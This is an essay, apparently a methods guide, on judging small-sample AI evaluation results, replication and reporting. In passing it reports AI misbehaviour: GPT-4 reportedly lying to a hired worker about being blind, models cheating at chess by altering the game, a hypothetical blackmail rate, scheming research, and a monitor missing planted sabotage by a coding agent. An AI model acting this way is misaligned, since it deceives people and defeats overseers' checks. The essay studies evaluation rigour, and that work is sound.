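Zhang's study has only nine combinations of model and world, with 12 passes in 45 trials (27%). If every combination had a success rate of 27%, about two of the nine would score zero on average, and four or more would do so about 10% of the time. The four zeros are therefore not very surprising, but it is surprising that three of them are in Decay World, leaving that world with no passes. If the 12 passes had fallen at random among the 45 trials, a whole world would have had no passes less than 1% of the time.

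### Comparing two small counts

Striking results are often contrasts, such as one configuration failing where another succeeds. Fisher's exact test, which helped to compare the two Cooling Tower results, also suits these contrasts. If one configuration passes 0 of 5 attempts and another passes 4 of 5, the four passes could be distributed among the ten attempts in 210 ways. In ten of these, five for each configuration, one configuration has all four passes, so p is 10/210, or 0.048.

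| Scores compared | Two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 0/5 and 5/5 | 0.008 |
| 0/5 and 4/5 | 0.048 |
| 0/5 and 3/5 | 0.17 |
| 0/5 and 2/5 | 0.44 |
| 0/5 and 1/5 | 1 |

With five attempts per configuration, only a gap of four or more passes gives a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test therefore misses most real differences. If one configuration succeeds 10% of the time and another 60%, the result is significant only 22% of the time.

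In the Aristotelian world, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed none of its five trials and GPT-5.5 passed four, so p for that comparison is just below 0.05. But this is the widest of the three gaps between models in that world, and p should allow for that. The six passes could fall among the 15 trials in 5,005 ways, and in 330 of them some pair of models differs by at least four passes, which gives a p of 0.066. The F=mv world also had six passes and Decay World had none, so the probability that chance alone would produce a gap this wide in at least one world is about 13%. A claim that GPT-5.5 is better than Gemini at this kind of reasoning needs fresh trials.

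Zhang's stage-by-stage results suggest a more specific claim to test. In the F=mv and Aristotelian worlds together, GPT-5.5 proposed acceptable rules in all ten trials and Gemini in only two. In its other eight trials, Gemini usually used ordinary physics, such as force causing acceleration. Fisher's test gives p = 0.0007 for the difference between the models, but this comparison was chosen after the results were known. The small p-value is a good reason to run new trials, but it can't replace them.

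The contrast between Decay World and the F=mv world is better supported, because Zhang ranked the worlds by difficulty before any trials ran. Zhang did not apply the check on how the rules are organised in Decay World. Leaving that check out for both worlds, the scores are 0/15 and 9/15 (p = 0.0007).

That calculation treats all 30 trials as independent, but five trials with one model have more in common than five trials with different models. Comparing each model only with itself accounts for this and gives p = 0.0003. But if the claim is about language models in general, there are only three comparisons, one for each model. All three models did better in the F=mv world. If the direction were a coin toss for each model, all three would go the same way in two out of eight cases (p = 0.25).

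The test also can't show why the scores differ. Each trial in Decay World required four numerical predictions, compared with three in the F=mv world, and had a longer list of banned words. The individual predictions do suggest a real difference in difficulty, though. In Decay World, 23 of the 60 numerical predictions had the right direction but the wrong size, compared with none of the 45 in the F=mv world.

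### Planning the new attempts

The success rate that the evaluator wants to rule out should determine the number of fresh attempts. To say that a configuration succeeds less than 30% of the time, they need nine failures in a row, because a configuration with a 30% success rate would fail all nine attempts only about 4% of the time (0.7⁹). They should write down beforehand what they will report if one of the nine passes, since even a configuration with a true success rate of 5% has a 37% chance of passing at least once. If exactly one passes, the upper bound on the success rate is 43%, and the configuration can evidently do the task.

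The evaluator should analyse the new attempts alone. They chose the configuration because its first five attempts all failed, so including those attempts would bias the estimated success rate downward. If the true rate is 50%, nine new attempts will contain 4.5 passes on average, which gives the correct rate. Adding the first five makes it 4.5 passes in 14 attempts, or 32%. The report should still list both sets of results separately.

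If the evaluator tested only one configuration and planned from the start to extend a run of zeros, there was no selection, and every attempt should count, including the initial zeros.

When the striking result is a difference between two configurations, the evaluator needs to rerun both, because luck may have contributed as much to the high score as to the low one. They should also expect the gap to shrink. Vaccaro notes that in the project that repeated published psychology studies, the effects were about half as large the second time. An evaluator who saw 0/5 and 5/5 might therefore plan for a gap of 50 percentage points, such as 10% against 60%. Ten attempts with each configuration would detect that gap 47% of the time, and 17 would detect it 83% of the time.

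Running 17 trials on each side of one of Zhang's contrasts would cost about $32 in calls to the models and judges, at the prices of the earlier Aristotelian round. A person would also have to settle about 50 disagreements between the judges, so labour again matters more than computing.

A replication should use the same criterion, scorer, prompt, tools, budget and model version. If the provider has withdrawn that version, new runs test a different configuration, and the original zero can no longer be replicated. Changing conditions that shouldn't affect the result, such as the day and the machine, helps expose a temporary fault as a difference between the two sets of runs. The evaluator can also rerun a configuration that did well the first time. If it now fails every attempt too, the evaluator should suspect the equipment.

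### Two-stage trials

Cancer researchers have long planned small trials in stages, so that few patients receive a drug that does nothing. Gehan proposed one of the first such designs in 1961. *Re-formulating Gehan’s design as a flexible two-stage single-arm trial* explains that doctors treat a small first group and continue only if at least one tumour responds. They make the second group large enough to estimate the response rate with a chosen precision. If a 20% response rate would make a drug worth pursuing, a drug with that rate has only a 4.4% chance of producing no responses in a first group of 14 patients.

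Simon's 1989 designs largely replaced Gehan's. They use two response rates, one too low to be of interest and one high enough to be promising. *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?* describes how researchers fix the size of both stages, the number of responses needed to continue, and the total needed at the end before the trial starts. They choose these numbers to keep the false positive and false negative rates below set limits. Many combinations satisfy the limits, and Simon's "optimal" design is the one that uses the fewest patients on average if the true response rate is the lower one.

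In *A phase 2 study of stereotactic body radiation therapy*, for example, a response rate of 60% counted as uninteresting and 80% as promising. The doctors planned to treat 11 patients and stop if six or fewer responded. Otherwise they would treat 27 more and recommend the treatment for further study if at least 27 of all 38 responded. If the true rate was 60%, the trial had a 47% chance of stopping after the first 11 patients and a 9.7% chance of wrongly recommending the treatment.

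An evaluator can do the same with a model. Suppose a success rate of 5% is too low to matter and 25% would be important. The evaluator makes nine attempts and stops if none passes. Otherwise they make eight more, and claim a rate above 5% only if at least three of the 17 pass. If the true rate is 5%, they will make this claim wrongly 4.7% of the time and need about 12 attempts on average. If the true rate is 25%, they will make the claim 81% of the time.

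Stopping after nine failures makes sense for a company that is looking for a useful model and has others to try. It makes less sense for a safety evaluator, because a model that succeeds at a dangerous task 5% of the time has a 63% chance of failing nine attempts in a row.

This is different from adding runs until the evaluator gets the result they want. Suppose the true rate is 5%, and an evaluator who hopes to show that it is higher checks after every attempt from the fifth onward, stopping as soon as an ordinary one-sided test gives p below 0.05. They have a 9% chance of making the false claim by the 28th attempt, and if they never give up, they are certain to make it eventually. Researchers using Simon's designs also look at the results partway through, but they fix the number of looks in advance and account for them in the error rates. If every attempt so far has failed, adding more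 to lower the upper bound on the success rate is still harmless.

### Repeating the runs and changing the conditions

Evaluators should usually repeat the runs with the same configuration, to test whether they get the same result again, before changing the prompt, the task or the model to test how far the result extends. If a configuration scores 0/5, and the evaluator then rewrites the prompt and gets 3/5, they can't tell whether the prompt matters or the zero was luck.

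In *WORDPOLO* (McDonald and Emami, 2026), the change of tasks mattered most. Players of the game WordPolo have 100 guesses to find a secret word, and after each guess they learn how close it is in meaning to that word. Without its reasoning mode, Qwen 3 found 36% of the words in a set of 50 puzzles, but only 18% in the full set of 1,500. On the smaller and full sets respectively, the other three models tested on both scored 42% and 35%, 6% and 4%, and 16% and 16%. Their scores on the full set lay within the 95% intervals from the smaller set.

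Qwen's drop is unlikely to be luck. If its success rate on a random puzzle were 18%, it would find at least 18 of 50 words about one time in 500. McDonald and Emami picked the 50 puzzles by hand, ten from each of five categories such as people and places, so that people could play them too. Common words like "teacher" and "garden" may have suited this model unusually well. More runs on the same 50 puzzles would have shown only that it does well on those puzzles.

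One of the paper's most striking results comes from the hand-picked set alone. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen 3 found only 12% of the 50 words, so reasoning seemed to make it worse. McDonald and Emami argue that this finding still holds because the score without reasoning, 36%, is well above 12%. But a claim about the game in general should use the full set, where Qwen 3 scored 18% without reasoning and nobody knows what it would score with reasoning. If it also scored 12% there, the gap would be 6 points instead of 24.

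Changing the prompt did not reverse the effect. With different examples in the instructions, Qwen 3 found 30% of the same 50 words without reasoning and 12% with it. The gap does not depend on one wording, then, but it may depend on these puzzles. Playing all 1,500 with the reasoning version could take up to 150,000 guesses. A random sample of 200 would take far fewer guesses to show whether the gap is closer to 24 points or 6.

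A replication may confirm only some of a study's findings. Another team tested the claims of *The Illusion of Thinking* on a different model and again found failure at around eight disks in Tower of Hanoi, but did not find the collapse on larger River Crossing puzzles.

Fresh runs with the same scorer can't reveal a fault in the scorer. A post on the forum LessWrong, *scheming evals mislead in both directions*, describes an automatic detector that flagged scheming where there was none. The researchers noticed the error only when they read the transcripts by hand, and they eventually traced it to a particular line of code. According to the post, others have independently replicated its finding that the models' behaviour showed no effect.

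### Testing the claim on the next model

Some false findings replicate perfectly because the researcher chose the prompt that produces them. If fifteen prompts give different results and the researcher reports the one that scores zero, that prompt may score zero every time. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, warn about this. Rerunning a published configuration on the same model can make a result look reproducible even though the researcher selected it for its conclusion. (P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.)

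Their remedy is to test the claim on a model that has not been released yet. The researcher tries out the procedure on current models, then registers the whole experiment, including which kinds of future model qualify. The researcher then runs the test that counts on the first qualifying model released after registration, so nobody outside its developer can have tuned a prompt on it.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions where they knew there was nothing to find. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was whether people ate less on the second of two days, with no diet or other treatment between them. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as producing a false finding if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the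 time.

Thomas and colleagues could follow 23 false findings about the reviews and 44 about the diets to the next model. Of these, 17 of the 23 (74%) and 32 of the 44 (73%) did not recur. These totals include results from six models released after the experiment was registered. The first of the six, Grok 4.20, came out six days after registration and served as the main test. Seven combinations had given a false finding on the model before it, and six of them did not give one on Grok 4.20. That is encouraging, but seven cases and one new model are too few for a precise estimate.

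The figure for the diets is close to what chance alone would give. A model answering at random would have about a 31% chance of choosing the second day at least 53 times out of 100, so about 69% of false findings would disappear on a fresh draw. In this task, the new model seems to have worked mainly as an independent second test. That test would be stricter with a threshold of 59%, which Thomas and colleagues give as the point of statistical significance, because a model answering at random would then repeat the false finding only about 4% of the time.

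They also checked whether the second test detects real effects, since a test that rejects everything would be useless. They resampled the food diaries so that people ate less on the second day, by varying amounts. The next model detected these effects about as often as the same model did when they measured it again. A researcher who registered on a random day in the ten months they studied would have waited only 14.5 days on average for a qualifying model.

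When the result is zero successes, this method suits claims about models in general. For example, the next model is a fair test of the claim that language models find Decay World harder than the F=mv world. But a later model's pass doesn't count against the claim that Gemini 3.1 Pro fails in the Aristotelian world, because the later model may be better. Testing that claim requires fresh trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

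### One striking transcript

Some of the most widely reported findings about AI come from single episodes, not from counts of how often a behaviour occurred. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI, 2025) criticises the reliance on such episodes in research on scheming, which means an AI system secretly pursuing goals that its developers don't want. The paper compares this research to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

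The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers took this as a new phrase, but they had not worked out how often two signs would fit the situation by chance. An animal that signs all day for years will produce some pairs that fit, just as a grid of 40 configurations will produce some zeros. The field lost its funding after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

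Summerfield and colleagues see the same weakness in a well-known story about GPT-4, which reportedly hired an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) and falsely claimed to be blind. A researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing for the model, and the prompts and transcript are not public. Readers can't tell how much of the plan came from GPT-4, so the episode is weak evidence even that the model can do this unaided.

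They recommend that researchers report how often a behaviour occurred and under what conditions. The same word can describe very different rates. One paper said that models "often" cheated at chess by altering the game, but the rates were 74% for OpenAI's o3 and 8% for DeepSeek-R1.

Some researchers argue that a single case is enough for anyone concerned with the worst a model might do, and they present their example only as proof that the behaviour is possible. Summerfield and colleagues answer that one case could be a random slip. A tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and we can tell which only from the pattern over many calls.

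Both sides are right about different claims. One genuine case shows that a model can produce the behaviour, and later failures don't change that. It doesn't show how often the model does so, or why. If a model blackmails someone in one run out of five, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 66%, with each limit taken separately at 95% confidence. If the researcher looked through thousands of transcripts and published one, the rate could be far lower.

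Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reported that the paper seemed to cast doubt on one of the main ways of checking whether models misbehave. Mayne writes in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that some researchers thought the paper summed up problems they had complained about for years, while others said privately that it missed the point. Mayne finds the paper's main recommendations hard to argue against and suspects that the disagreement is mostly about how far they apply.

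### What to report at once

A pass and a zero need different treatment because one genuine pass disproves the claim that a model can't do a task, while no number of zeros can prove it. After a pass, the evaluator should check the transcript and the scorer, and can then report the result without replicating it. Replication is needed only to estimate the success rate.

| Finding | What to do before reporting it |
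|---|---|
| A pass after a claim of "never" | Check that the pass is genuine, then report it |
| A zero from the only configuration tested, as expected | Run a positive control, then report 0/n with its upper bound |
| A surprising zero, or one picked out of many | Make fresh attempts and analyse them separately |
| A surprising contrast | Make fresh attempts with both configurations |
| An urgent safety finding | Check the transcripts, then report it as unreplicated |

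Whether a zero is surprising depends on what the evaluator expected. If a model has passed easier versions of a task about half the time and then scores 0/5, a broken tool or a bad prompt is a serious possibility, and fresh attempts are worthwhile. If weaker and stronger models have all failed the same task, another 0/5 adds little and hardly needs replicating.

When a replication is too expensive, the evaluator can publish the count, say how many other configurations they tested, and leave the striking claim out of the title and abstract.

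Some safety findings should be reported before they are replicated. Suppose a company relies on a monitoring program to catch sabotage by its coding agent, and the monitor misses all five attempts that testers plant. If the five attempts are independent and typical of real sabotage, the monitor catches fewer than about 45% of such attempts, at 95% confidence. The testers should tell the company the same day, and other users of the monitor soon after. A false alarm would waste some effort on extra checks, but if the finding is right, sabotage could go unnoticed for as long as the testers wait to report it.

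A reassuring result of zero successes is seldom urgent to report. If a model fails all five attempts at a dangerous task, reporting this early protects nobody, and it could persuade a developer to drop precautions that the model's real success rate would justify.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that early, less thorough reports are sometimes warranted because models change every few months, but they think the field has put too much weight on speed. They also reject the argument that any evidence should count because the danger is so great. If safety researchers publish claims that don't hold up, people will be slower to believe the next one. Their view seems right about how strong a claim should be, but not necessarily about when to publish it, since an evaluator can report 0/5 immediately without claiming more than that result supports.

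Others can cite a finding without repeating the label that says it is unreplicated. Summerfield and colleagues describe a research note that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, published with a warning that the analysis was less rigorous than in its papers. They praise the warning but point out that it can't stop others from citing the note as firm evidence. Putting "unreplicated" in a report's title and first sentence makes the label harder to overlook. The report should also state the number of attempts, how the authors chose this result, and when they expect to finish the replication.

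Recommendations based on an early finding need the same care. Apollo Research writes in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* that it is still unsure whether its advice not to deploy one model was right or too cautious, and that it plans to make future recommendations more specific. For example, evaluators could recommend delaying a release until a second set of runs is complete, so the developer knows what evidence would change the advice. They should then publish the second set, whatever it shows, in the same place and as prominently as the first.
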